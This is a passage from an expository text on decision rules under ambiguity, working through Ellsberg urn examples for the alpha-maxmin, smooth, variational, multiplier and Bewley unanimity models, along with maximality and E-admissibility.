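so α = 1 gives the maxmin rule and α = 0 gives its optimistic opposite. An agent who considers every mix and has an α of 2/3 also values black at 2/9 and "red or yellow" at 5/9. Machina and Siniscalchi use this case to show that observers cannot separate α from the set of priors. They describe the matching maxmin set as one in which black has at least 2/9, but yellow must have at least 2/9 too, or "red or yellow" would be worth only 1/3.

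The same choices therefore fit someone who has ruled out the extreme mixes, someone who has a best guess but only partly trusts it, and someone who rules out nothing but gives some weight to the best case. A change in α can have the same effect as a change in the set of probabilities, so α is not necessarily a measure of ambiguity aversion.

When an urn has more than two colours, the α-maxmin rule can explain choices that the maxmin rule cannot. In Ellsberg's unknown urn with up to ten colours, the chance of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 1, so an agent who considers every mix values a bet on red at 1 − α. She prefers this bet to a known 10 per cent chance if α is below 0.9. If red is the only losing colour, the unknown bet is still worth 1 − α, and she prefers a known 90 per cent chance if α is above 0.1. With α at 0.7, she makes both of the choices that Ellsberg expected. She also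 avoids his unknown urn with two colours, where she values a bet on either colour at 0.3. A maxmin agent who treats the ten colours alike can never prefer the unknown bet on red to the known 10 per cent chance, because her lowest probability for red is at most 0.1.

Economists use the α-maxmin rule for this reason. Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, cite evidence that people seek ambiguity when they feel competent or when an event is unlikely. They also cite axioms for the rule that Hartmann published in 2023, ten years after Machina and Siniscalchi reported that no general characterisation was available. Fan and colleagues model an economy with one representative investor who is unsure how fast total income will grow. For plausible settings, a higher α lowers the interest rate on safe assets and raises the extra return investors demand for holding stocks.

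In this model, ambiguity aversion is only a small part of the explanation for that extra return, which has long seemed too large for standard theory. Even with very high ambiguity aversion, Fan and colleagues need a coefficient of risk aversion above twenty to match the observed premium, which they consider unrealistic, and the model's stock prices still fluctuate too little. They also prove that prices would be the same if the investor saw no ambiguity and believed a single forecast, usually a more pessimistic one. It is therefore impossible to tell from asset prices alone whether the investor is averse to ambiguity or just believes that forecast.

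### A cent or a bet on black

Critics of the maxmin rule complain that it lets a remote possibility outweigh likely gains. With the wide set of priors, the agent prefers a sure cent to a bet that pays $100 on black, even though 60 of the 61 possible mixes contain at least one black ball and a single black ball makes the bet worth $1.11 on average. Or suppose a tennis match is over and she hasn't heard who won. If she reasons that each player's probability of having won is now either 0 or 1, and puts both values in her set, she will refuse a bet on either player at odds of a billion to one.

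A defender of the rule can answer that these sets are badly chosen. With the narrower set, the agent would pay about $22 for the bet on black, if she values small sums in proportion to their size. She also doesn't have to include 0 and 1 for the tennis match, since an event can be settled without her having any evidence of which way. This is a fair answer, but it means that whether the rule gives sensible results depends almost entirely on the choice of set.

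Savage discussed another approach, minimax regret. An act's regret under a prior is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best act's, and the agent picks the act whose greatest regret is smallest. Her greatest regret is one cent if she takes the bet on black and more than $66 if she takes the cent, so she bets.

But minimax regret does not explain Ellsberg's choices. Between red and black, each bet can fall short of the other by as much as 1/3, so the agent is indifferent, and the same is true of the other pair. If she can also bet on yellow, the greatest regret from choosing black rises to 2/3, since all 60 balls may be yellow, while the greatest regret from choosing red stays at 1/3, so she chooses red. Her preference between red and black therefore depends on whether she is offered a bet she doesn't take. Ellsberg noted that such an agent cannot violate the sure-thing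 principle, because a payment common to both acts cancels out, but that she gives up a single ranking of all acts.

The maxmin rule is also less cautious than it sounds, because it guards against unknown odds but not against known risks. Suppose an agent can have an envelope that contains either $2 or $10, and she has no idea which. She could instead take a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of winning $99,500, which gains $5 on average. If her utility is proportional to money, she values the envelope at $2 and takes the gamble, even though she will almost certainly lose $1,000.

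A person's utility function should reflect how much she minds losing money, and Bayesian critics argue that this can provide all the caution she needs. If a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a maxmin agent won't pay $500 for a ticket that returns $1,100 on heads, because at worst she expects to lose $60. She won't buy the matching ticket on tails either, but she will buy both together for a sure gain of $100. A risk-averse Bayesian might make the same choices, because losing $500 hurts her more than gaining $600 helps.

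This argument explains much everyday prudence, but not Ellsberg's choices, which a Bayesian cannot account for by adjusting the utility of $100.

### Which unknowns deserve a set?

The maxmin agent assumes the worst about the mix of balls but not about which ball comes out. She would assume the worst about both if her set contained every probability measure over the three colours. For each act, she would then put all the probability on the colour that gave her the lowest utility, and value the act at that utility. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule of this kind in 1950 for problems in which the experimenter has no prior distribution or doesn't know it.

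Wald's rule, applied to the colours, gives all four of Ellsberg's bets a value of 0, because each can lose. It therefore can't explain a preference for red over black. Ellsberg pointed this out and added that averaging the worst and best payoffs, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested, doesn't help, because the four bets also have the same best payoff.

The result changes if the states are the 61 possible urns and each bet's payoff in a state is its chance of winning with that urn. Wald's rule then gives 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, as the maxmin rule does with the wide set. This setup is closer to Wald's own problems, in which the unknown is a probability distribution, and Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that their theorem helps explain his rule in this form. But how pessimistic the agent is now depends on which uncertainties she treats as unknown odds and which as ordinary chance.

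Ellsberg had a reason for the set of distributions he used in the urn example. The subject knows that a third of the balls are red, so she can rule out every distribution that doesn't fit this, but she cannot single out one of the rest. Her situation therefore lies between complete ignorance and ordinary risk. Evidence could narrow the set further. Suppose she draws 100 balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and 30 are black. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of black balls runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. If she uses this range as her set, a bet on black is worth 0.21 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 0.61, and she still makes Ellsberg's choices. After 10,000 draws with the same share of black, the range is about 0.291 to 0.309. She then prefers red to black and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", as Savage's theory allows.

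Building the set from data answers much of the complaint that it is arbitrary, though the agent still has to choose the 95 per cent. Small samples may not change people's behaviour much. Ellsberg reported, informally, that drawing a balanced sample of two or four balls from a two-colour urn of unknown composition made people somewhat more willing to bet on that urn but did not change the usual pattern.

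Even when the set of priors is settled, someone may ask why the agent should judge a choice by the worst of them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a partial defence by using one set of priors for two standards. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. In the urn example, "black or yellow" is more likely than red under every prior, so anyone who accepts the set should prefer to bet on it. Whether red is more likely than black depends on the prior, and the maxmin rule cautiously chooses the bet with the higher minimum. But an agent who averaged the priors would also follow any ranking that holds under all of them, so the caution needs further justification.

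### A Bayesian with an enemy

If a Bayesian believes she faces an enemy, like the stranger who mixes the balls after hearing her bet, her expected utilities equal the maxmin values. Some Bayesians use this to argue against the rule. They say that expected utility already recommends caution when there is an opponent, and that when there isn't one, the maxmin agent passes up good bets as though every doubt were certain to be resolved against her, even doubts about an urn that someone filled last week.

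Ellsberg had already distinguished suspicion from ambiguity. A subject's best estimate can take into account how likely the experimenter is to have rigged the urn, and in which direction. She may still have little confidence in that estimate, and his rule accounts for this without requiring her to predict that the urn is rigged against her.

The imitation also depends on when the enemy acts. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. If the enemy waits to see how the coin lands, he can fill the urn with the other colour, and the Bayesian's chance of winning is 0. The maxmin agent values the same coin toss at 1/3. To match that value, the Bayesian must believe that the enemy learns of the toss but has to fill the urn before the coin lands.

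Another imitator believes that all 61 urns exist, each with a copy of her facing it, and cares only about the copy with the worst odds. That copy faces the urn with no black balls when she bets on black, and the urn with no yellow balls when she bets on yellow. She maximises expected utility only if the utility of a prize can depend on the act that might win it, which Savage's theory doesn't allow because it assigns utilities to outcomes alone.

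Evidence can also distinguish the maxmin agent from the Bayesian who believes she faces an enemy. If both learn that someone sealed the urn before anyone had thought of the bets, the Bayesian no longer has a reason to prefer red, but the maxmin agent still does because she doesn't know how many of the 60 balls are black.

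## Are there less pessimistic rules?

The maxmin rule ignores how plausible each prior in the set is, so an agent with the widest set for the 90-ball urn would rather have a cent than a bet on black. Economists have softened the rule mainly by giving each prior a probability or by adding a penalty that makes implausible priors matter less.

### A probability over priors

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule with probabilities for the priors. The agent calculates an act's expected utility under each prior π, applies an increasing function φ to the result, and averages the transformed values using her probability μ over the priors:

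V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

Suppose φ is the square root function, and she thinks the urn has either no yellow balls or no black balls, each with probability 1/2.

| Bet | Expected utility, no yellow balls | Expected utility, no black balls | Average of square roots | Equally good known chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.167 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 0.789 | 0.622 |
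| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 | 0.667 |

She makes Ellsberg's choices. The last column reverses the square root and shows that she values the bet on black as much as a known one-in-six chance of $100. A maxmin agent with the same two priors would value that bet at 0.

The shape of φ determines her attitude to ambiguity, much as the shape of u determines her attitude to risk. The square root is concave, so it gets flatter as expected utility rises. Moving from 1/3 to 2/3 therefore adds less to the average than moving from 1/3 to 0 subtracts. A convex φ would make her seek ambiguity.

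Her probabilities for the priors matter too. If she thinks all 61 mixes are equally likely, the bet on black is as good to her as a bet with a known chance of about 0.29. John could treat his five heart-disease calculators the same way. If he trusts them equally and values money in proportion to its amount, a ticket that pays $100 on heart disease is worth about $35 to him under the square-root rule. It would be worth $36 if he used the average of the calculators, and $25 under the maxmin rule.

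The model is called smooth because a small change in payoffs never changes the weights suddenly, whereas under the maxmin rule it can. A maxmin agent who thinks there are between 20 and 40 black balls, and who starts from a sure income, won't buy even a tiny bet on black for more than 2/9 of the prize or sell one for less than 4/9. An agent with a smooth φ and a symmetrical μ will trade tiny bets at prices close to 1/3 and becomes cautious only as the stakes grow.

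### Why not just average?

If φ is linear, the smooth rule is ordinary Bayesian averaging over the priors, which gives each colour in the urn a probability of 1/3. A Bayesian and an ambiguity-averse agent can have the same μ and differ only in whether they combine the probability of a mix with the probability of a colour given that mix.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility when she knows the odds. She also maximises expected utility, possibly with a different utility function v, when she bets on which prior is right. Finally, she treats any act as a bet on the priors. For example, she treats the bet on black as paying nothing if the urn has no black balls and otherwise paying the sure amount she finds as good as a two-in-three chance of $100. The function φ converts u into v, and it is concave when she is more risk averse about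 the priors than about known odds.

They explain this extra caution with the example of a person whose best guess is that a certain expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed. She may trust this figure less than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and so act on it more cautiously. This is a reasonable description of how people feel, but Hill reports an objection to it as a theory of rational choice. The quality of her evidence should affect her beliefs, yet the model gives her ordinary probabilities and uses φ, which is supposed to describe her tastes, to account for the poor evidence.

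Halevy's experiment also fits poorly with this explanation. If people distrusted only poorly supported probabilities, many who dislike the unknown urn should still treat a two-step gamble with stated odds like the equivalent one-step gamble. But the subjects who treated the two gambles alike were typically ambiguity neutral.

### Can choices separate belief from attitude?

The smooth model appeals to economists mainly because it represents belief (μ) separately from attitude toward ambiguity (φ). In the maxmin model, a larger set of priors may mean that an agent knows less or that she is more cautious. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of an employer and a worker who have the same information about output. In the smooth model, an economist can study how their contract changes when the worker becomes more averse to ambiguity by keeping μ fixed and making the worker's φ more concave.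 There is no known way to do the same by changing the set of priors in the maxmin model.

But we can't infer μ and φ separately from how an agent values the four urn bets. Let φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), where a smaller θ means more aversion to ambiguity. One agent thinks the urn is equally likely to have 0 or 60 black balls, and has a θ of about 0.46. Another thinks it is equally likely to have 15 or 45, and has a θ of about 0.08. Both value the bet on black at about 2/9 and the bet on "red or yellow" at about 5/9.

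A bet on the contents of the urn would distinguish the two agents, since only the second would pay for a prize that depends on there being exactly 15 black balls. The model relies on bets of this kind, and also assumes that φ stays the same when an agent's beliefs change. Counting the balls would settle a bet on an urn, but nobody can check which forecast of an economy had the right probabilities. One proposed answer is to use bets on observable events associated with each prior, such as one expert turning out to be the best informed.

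Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts instead. They study the case where the agent believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. This assumption is natural for an urn one can draw from repeatedly, but less so for the outbreak of a particular war.

### A cost for every prior

An agent can also take some priors less seriously than others without giving them probabilities. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised agents who value an act at

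V(f) = the minimum, over all p, of E_p[u(f)] + c(p).

The penalty c(p) is never negative and is zero for at least one prior. A prior with a high penalty rarely gives the minimum, so it rarely affects the agent's choice. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) compares the rule to a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities to harm the agent but incurs a larger penalty for some choices than for others.

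For the urn, let b be the probability of black, fix red at 1/3, and let the cost be 9/4 × (b − 1/3)². For a bet on black, the minimum is at b = 1/9, where the expected utility and the cost are both 1/9, so the bet is worth 2/9. For "red or yellow", the minimum is at b = 5/9, and the value is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The other two bets keep their known values of 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent makes Ellsberg's choices. The maxmin rule gives the same values when the number of black balls can be anywhere from 20 to 40.

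The two rules give different values when the stakes change. If the prize has a tenth of the utility, the maxmin agent still values the bet on black at two-thirds of the bet on red. The agent with the quadratic cost values it at about 97 per cent of the bet on red, because the imagined opponent gains less by harming her but faces the same cost for distorting the odds. Variational preferences keep only part of certainty independence. Adding the same utility to every outcome never changes the agent's ranking, but multiplying all utilities by the same number can.

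Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for priors inside a set and infinite for those outside it, and expected utility is the case in which only one prior has a finite penalty.

Hill describes another way to link caution to stakes, which he has helped develop. The agent has several sets of priors, one inside another, and uses a larger set when more is at stake. She might bet a dollar as if the urn had 30 black balls, bet $100 while considering everything from 20 to 40, and consider every mix before risking her house. The sets describe her confidence in her beliefs and the rule for choosing among them describes her caution, whereas the cost function in the variational rule mixes the two.

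### The multiplier rule

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two American economists, needed a rule for people who use a model of the economy without fully trusting it. They adapted robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work even if the engineer's model is somewhat wrong. In their multiplier rule, the agent has a best guess q, called the reference model, and the cost of any other prior p is θ times its relative entropy from q:

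c(p) = θ × Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum is over the states s. Relative entropy is zero if p equals q and grows as they move apart. A large θ makes departures expensive, which means that the agent trusts her model.

The minimum has a simple formula. Moving a little probability from one state to another cannot lower the total at the minimum, so u(f(s)) + θ log[p(s)/q(s)] must be the same number in every state. It follows that p(s) is proportional to q(s)e^(−u(f(s))/θ), which shifts probability towards the bad states. The constant number is also the value of the act:

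V(f) = −θ log Σ q(s)e^(−u(f(s))/θ).

A bet has a utility of 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the coin is fair in the reference model. If θ = 1, the bet's value is −log[(e^(−1) + 1)/2], or about 0.38, compared with an expected utility of 0.5. The minimising prior gives heads a probability of 0.269, and its penalty is 0.111.

| θ | Probability of heads at the minimum | Value of the bet |
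|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.49 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As θ grows without limit, the rule approaches expected utility under the reference model. As θ approaches 0, the value approaches the utility of the worst outcome that has positive probability under q. This is Wald's rule, the most pessimistic case of maxmin. Hansen and Sargent proposed another version that replaces the penalty on relative entropy with a fixed limit, which makes it an ordinary maxmin rule. With a limit of 0.111, the coin bet is worth 0.27. Economists use the multiplier version more often because it is easier to calculate, and Strzalecki lists applications to monetary policy, taxation and asset prices.

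### Does the multiplier agent make Ellsberg's choices?

The agent does not make Ellsberg's choices if the states are the colours and there is a single reference model, q. The formula ranks acts by the average of −e^(−u/θ) under q, which is the same as maximising expected utility with a more concave utility function. If q gives each colour 1/3 and θ is 1, bets on red and black are both worth 0.237, and both two-colour bets are worth 0.547. No other q produces Ellsberg's choices either, because the agent prefers whichever bet is more likely to win under q.

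Strzalecki obtains ambiguity aversion by treating known and unknown odds differently. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, a bet on the known urn is a lottery whose odds the agent doesn't doubt, so it is worth 0.5. The colour drawn from the unknown urn is a state, so a bet on it is worth 0.38 with θ = 1. The same approach works for the 90-ball urn if the states are the possible mixes and each bet pays a lottery with known odds. This is the smooth model with an exponential φ. With the two extreme mixes equally likely and θ = 1, the agent prefers red (0.333) to black (0.279), and "black or yellow" (0.667) to "red or yellow" (0.612).

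He also proved that, if at least three separate events matter to the agent, the multiplier rules are exactly the variational rules that satisfy the sure-thing principle. These rules still allow ambiguity aversion because his version of the principle applies only to the uncertain states, while Ellsberg's choices arise when the agent compares a bet on those states with a lottery.

An economist who sees only choices among uncertain investments therefore can't tell whether an investor distrusts her model or is very risk averse. Strzalecki suggests using Ellsberg's urns to distinguish the two. Suppose a winning bet on either urn pays $100, which has a utility of 1. If someone values a bet on the known urn at $50 and a bet on the unknown urn at $38, then her utility is proportional to money in this case and θ is about 1. Economists could then check whether people's measured caution is anywhere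 near the amount that a macroeconomic model requires.

### When every model may be wrong

The agent in the smooth model assumes that one of her priors is right. *Making Decisions Under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) provides axioms for an agent who doesn't assume this. She has good reasons for each of her models but regards them all as simplifications. With the urn, she might worry both about the mix of black and yellow balls and about whether the person drawing the ball is peeking.

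One version of their rule has separate parameters for two kinds of doubt. The agent evaluates each model with the multiplier rule, using a parameter λ for her doubts about that model. She then combines the results with an exponential φ, using a parameter ξ for her doubts about how probable the models are. A smaller λ or ξ means more doubt.

Economists often replace such a rule with a single multiplier rule based on the average of the models. Hansen and Sargent had already shown that λ = ξ is enough to justify this. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) proves that the two costs form a single relative-entropy cost only if λ = ξ. When the parameters are equal, disagreement among the models matters only through their average. Hashidate also shows that the exponential function is the only φ that allows this simplification in general, and that relative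 entropy is the only suitable cost within a standard family of distance measures.

In one of his examples, an investor has two equally likely forecasts. The first gives a boom a probability of 0.5 and a crash 0.2, the second swaps those numbers, and both give a normal year 0.3. If λ = 1 and ξ = 3, a multiplier rule based on the average forecast needs θ = 1 to match her value for a claim that pays out in a normal year, and about 1.06 for one that pays out in a boom. No single θ fits both, because the forecasts give a boom different probabilities.

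Suppose that an agent facing Ellsberg's urn considers the two extreme mixes equally likely and also doubts the draw itself. If λ and ξ are both 1, she values red and black at 0.237 each and is indifferent between them. If λ is 3 and ξ is 1, she values red at 0.298 and black at 0.266, so she avoids the unknown odds. If λ is 1 and ξ is 3, she values red at 0.237 and black at 0.261, so she seeks the unknown odds. Setting λ equal to ξ is convenient, but it removes Ellsberg's choices. An economist who does this should have a reason to think that people doubt each model exactly as much as they doubt its probability.

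*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies this kind of agent in games that people play repeatedly with only partial information about what others did. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and some equilibria require a player to choose at random between actions that she finds equally good. Formenti shows that these may stop being equilibria when players fear that their models are wrong. In the coin bet, for example, a player might be indifferent between a sure utility of 0.5 and a bet on an opponent's fair coin. If she doubts that the coin is fair and has a θ of 1, the bet is worth only 0.38 to her, so she will no longer choose between the two at random. Under further assumptions, including that players observe their own payoffs, the usual equilibria return.

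### What each rule requires

The rules can be compared on the bet on black, using the parameters from the examples above.

| Rule | What the agent must specify | Value of the bet on black | How she calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, all mixes | A set of priors | 0 | Finds the worst prior in the set |
| Smooth, two extreme mixes, square root | A probability for each prior, and φ | 0.17 | Averages over the priors |
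| Variational, quadratic cost | A cost for every prior | 0.22 | Minimises over all priors |
| Multiplier, two extreme mixes, θ = 1 | A reference probability for each mix, and θ | 0.28 | Uses the exponential formula |
| Expected utility, equal chances | One prior | 0.33 | Averages over the colours |

How pessimistic a rule is depends mostly on its parameters. A maxmin agent with a narrow set of priors can value the bet at almost 1/3, while a smooth agent with a very concave φ can value it at almost 0. For example, with an exponential φ and the two extreme mixes, the bet is worth 0.07 if θ is 0.1 and 0.007 if θ is 0.01. As φ becomes more and more concave, the smooth rule approaches maxmin over all the priors to which μ gives positive probability, however small.

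The inputs each rule needs are a better reason to prefer one to another. Someone who can defend probabilities for the priors can use the smooth rule, which is flexible and needs only ordinary averaging. The health official deciding on the vaccine may be able to say which death rates are credible, which is all the maxmin rule needs. The smooth rule also needs a probability for each rate, and if she has no good grounds for a single probability of death, she is unlikely to have better grounds for these probabilities.

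## What if some options cannot be compared?

The maxmin rule and its milder variants give every act a value, so an agent who follows one of them can rank any two acts. An agent with a set of priors could instead rank two acts only if their ranking is the same under every prior. She would then give up completeness, the part of Savage's first condition that requires her to judge at least one of any two acts to be as good as the other.

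### When every prior agrees

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, set out a theory of this kind, which he had first circulated in 1986. Under his unanimity rule, an agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every prior P in her set.

Bewley dropped completeness but kept independence and most of Anscombe and Aumann's other assumptions. He showed that the remaining assumptions lead to a set of priors instead of a single one, and acknowledged that others had proved much the same result before him.

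Suppose the agent thinks the urn with 30 red balls also contains between 20 and 40 black balls. The probability of black, b, is then between 2/9 and 4/9.

| Comparison | Difference in expected utility | Better bet |
|---|---|---|
| Red minus black | 1/3 − b, from −1/9 to 1/9 | Unranked |
| "Red or yellow" minus "black or yellow" | 1/3 − b, from −1/9 to 1/9 | Unranked |
| "Black or yellow" minus red | 1/3 | Black or yellow |
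| "Red or yellow" minus black | 1 − 2b, from 1/9 to 5/9 | Red or yellow |

If she considers every mix from 0 to 60 black balls, b can exceed 1/2, so the last pair becomes unranked too. But two bets can have overlapping ranges and still be ranked. With this wider set, the chance of winning is between 1/3 and 1 for "red or yellow" and between 0 and 2/3 for yellow. "Red or yellow" is still better, because its chance is higher by 1/3 for every mix.

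The first two rows of the table show the same difference because a payment common to both acts cancels out. Bewley's agent therefore obeys the sure-thing principle. She cannot prefer red to black and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". But neither pair is ranked, so she might still choose that way. Bewley concluded that Ellsberg's experiments neither confirm nor contradict his theory, and he considered the maxmin rule's fit with them an advantage of that rule.

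### Keeping the default

Bewley's main addition was the inertia assumption, which says that an agent keeps her default, or status quo, unless the alternative beats it under every prior. If she already holds the bet on red or the bet on black, she won't swap it for the other. In Ellsberg's experiment she starts with neither bet, so inertia doesn't help her choose.

Inertia leads to different behaviour from the maxmin rule when someone already faces a loss. John, for example, has a risk of heart disease between 0.25 and 0.53, and would face $100 in medical bills if he got it. Under the maxmin rule, he would pay $40 for a ticket that covers those bills. Under Bewley's rule, he stays uninsured because buying the ticket changes his expected wealth by between −$15 and +$13.

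Bewley thought this could help explain why many insurance markets don't exist. He cited experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that tend to confirm a gap between buying and selling prices when the probability is vague, even for buyers who would suffer the loss. He acknowledged that such gaps have many other possible explanations. People who disagree about how likely an event is may not bet on it either. In his model, two people will bet against each other only if the lowest probability one gives the event is above the highest probability the other gives it.

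Is it rational to favour the default? Bewley claimed only that rationality allows it. His difficulty was to say what the default is, since a perfectly rational agent could choose a plan for her whole life at the start. He offered three versions:

- The default is her existing plan, and she revises it only when an option appears that she had given no chance of appearing.
- She expects new options, but they are independent of the rest of her life. Bewley proved that some plan then takes up new options only when this is an improvement, and that no other plan beats it under every prior.
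- She makes rough plans because nobody can foresee everything, and abandons them only for an improvement.

The third version is the most realistic, but Bewley's own example shows that it can lead to poor choices. A person will earn either 3 or 5, and thinks the probability of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. She borrows 2 against this income, ignoring a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance. When someone does, she refuses because of inertia, since insurance would make her worse off if the probability is 1/6. Yet a plan to borrow slightly more, and buy a little insurance if offered, would have been better under every prior.

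### Unranked is different from equally good

If two options are equally good, a small improvement to either one should make it better than the other. A Bayesian who thinks red and black equally likely will prefer the bet on red if it also pays a cent whichever ball is drawn. A cent is not enough to make Bewley's agent prefer red. With 20 to 40 black balls and utility proportional to money, the bonus on either bet has to exceed $11.11 before that bet beats the other under every prior. The two bets are therefore unranked rather than equally good.

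One cannot treat "unranked" as a kind of indifference, because red is unranked against black, and black is unranked against red plus a cent, but red plus a cent is better than red.

An economist who infers preferences only from choices may doubt that any options are incomparable. Bewley himself raises the objection that someone who has chosen one option either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch, and either way she has made a choice. But an observer can test for inertia. An agent who shows it refuses to swap red for black plus a cent, and if she starts with black, she refuses to swap it for red plus a cent. No complete and transitive ranking of the bets explains both refusals, unless it changes with what she already owns.

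### Two ways to choose from a menu

The unanimity rule compares acts in pairs, but people often choose from longer menus. Two rules extend it:

- Under maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley defended, the agent may choose any option that no other option on the menu beats under every prior.
- Under E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, she may choose any option that has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one prior.

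An option that is best under some prior cannot lose to another option under every prior, so every E-admissible option is also maximal. But a maximal option need not be E-admissible. Suppose the agent knows nothing about an event A, so her priors give it every probability from 0 to 1. She can bet on A, bet on not-A, or take a sure utility of 0.4. Each bet yields a utility of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

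| Probability of A | Bet on A | Bet on not-A | Sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The sure amount is better than the bet on A if the probability of A is below 0.4, and better than the bet on not-A if it is above 0.6. Neither bet beats the sure amount under every prior, so it is maximal. But one of the bets is always worth at least 0.5, so the sure amount is never the best option and is not E-admissible.

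Because each bet could be worth 0, the maxmin rule picks the sure amount, the one option that Levi's rule excludes. The comparison in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) includes an optimistic rule, which ranks options by their highest expected utility and picks either bet. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a higher expected utility under every prior.

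A good argument for Levi's rule is that the agent can see she would not choose the sure amount, whichever of her priors she came to accept. But she has to choose before she accepts any of them. Knowing that one of the two bets is better helps her little if she can't tell which, and the wrong bet may be worth nothing.

If she tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, her expected utility is 0.5 under every prior, which beats the sure 0.4. Once the coin toss is an option, the sure amount is no longer maximal either. In general, the two rules agree if she can randomise among her options in any proportions and her set of priors is closed and convex. After the coin lands, she holds a bet that is unranked against the sure amount, so inertia would keep her from switching to it. Maximality is therefore most plausible when she has no way to randomise.

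Many people choose options that Levi's rule forbids. In Keren and Gerritsen's experiment, at least one of green and blue was more likely to win than red, whatever the mix, so red was not E-admissible. It was maximal, though, and a large majority chose it.

### Do these rules permit too much?

If some credible death rates favour vaccinating newborns and others don't, both rules allow the health official to do either. They therefore give her little guidance and give an economist little to predict. Bewley accepted that this might be a defect, but suspected that people's decisions really are indeterminate in such cases. In his view, a rational person does the best she can for her own interests and values, so either choice is rational when these don't favour one option.

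Some philosophers agree that there is nothing more to say. Hill reports that others add a procedure for these cases, such as keeping the status quo, postponing the decision, choosing at random or picking one prior from the set. A person who picks priors carelessly can make a series of choices that adds up to a sure loss, so she has to pick them coherently across decisions. If she does this by always using the same prior, she chooses exactly as a Bayesian would.

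Levi discussed using "security", roughly the worst case, when E-admissibility does not settle a choice. The decision-maker's choice can then depend on options she doesn't take. If the menu contains only the bet on A and the sure 0.4, both are E-admissible, and security favours the sure amount. Adding the bet on not-A means the sure amount is no longer E-admissible, so she may take the bet on A that she would otherwise have refused.

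### From unanimity to maxmin

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, complete the unanimity ranking with the maxmin rule. Their agent ranks acts by both of the standards described earlier, objective and subjective rationality. The first ranking is incomplete and contains the preferences she could convince other people to accept. The second is complete and contains the preferences that nobody could convince her are wrong. Two conditions connect them:

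- Consistency: if f is at least as good as g in the first ranking, it is at least as good in the second.
- Default to certainty: if the first ranking does not place an uncertain act at least as high as a sure outcome, the second ranking places the sure outcome strictly higher.

The bet on black with 20 to 40 black balls shows how these conditions produce the maxmin rule. Its lowest expected utility is 2/9. A sure utility of 0.2 is below this, so the bet is better under every prior, and by consistency she ranks it at least as high. A sure utility of 0.3 is above 2/9, so the bet is better under some priors and worse under others, and by default to certainty she takes the sure outcome. The same reasoning works for any sure utility below or above 2/9, so the bet is worth exactly 2/9 to her. Apart from these two conditions, the second ranking only has to be complete, transitive and continuous.

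The pessimism comes from the second condition. Gilboa and colleagues concede that even a slightly weaker version of this condition is far more demanding than consistency. Without the second condition, the second ranking could follow the maxmin rule with a smaller set of priors, or expected utility with a single prior from the original set.

Completing the ranking also removes the difference between options that are unranked and options that are equally good. The bets on black and on yellow are unranked at first, but in the maxmin ranking both are worth 2/9, so adding a cent to either one makes it better than the other.

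### Giving up some transitivity

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study agents who may violate transitivity as well as completeness. These agents still rank all lotteries with known odds completely and transitively, and they obey independence. Each has a collection of sets of priors, which one can picture as a panel of experts with one set each. The agent finds f at least as good as g if this holds under every prior of at least one expert:

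max over sets C, of the min over P in C, of {E_P[u(f)] − E_P[u(g)]} ≥ 0.

With one expert, this rule is unanimity. If each expert has only one prior, then f is at least as good as g whenever at least one prior favours f. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper called such preferences "justifiable" in 2011. They are complete but not transitive. For example, with 20 to 40 black balls, a bet on red is at least as good as a bet on black, and a bet on black is at least as good as a bet on red plus a cent, but a bet on red is not at least as good as the same bet plus a cent.

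Experts who disagree strongly can cause worse trouble. Suppose one thinks there are 10 to 20 black balls and another thinks there are 40 to 50. A sure utility of 0.25 is better than the bet on black under the first expert's priors, and the bet is better than a sure 0.4 under the second's. The agent accepts both comparisons, so she ranks 0.25 above a bet that she ranks above 0.4.

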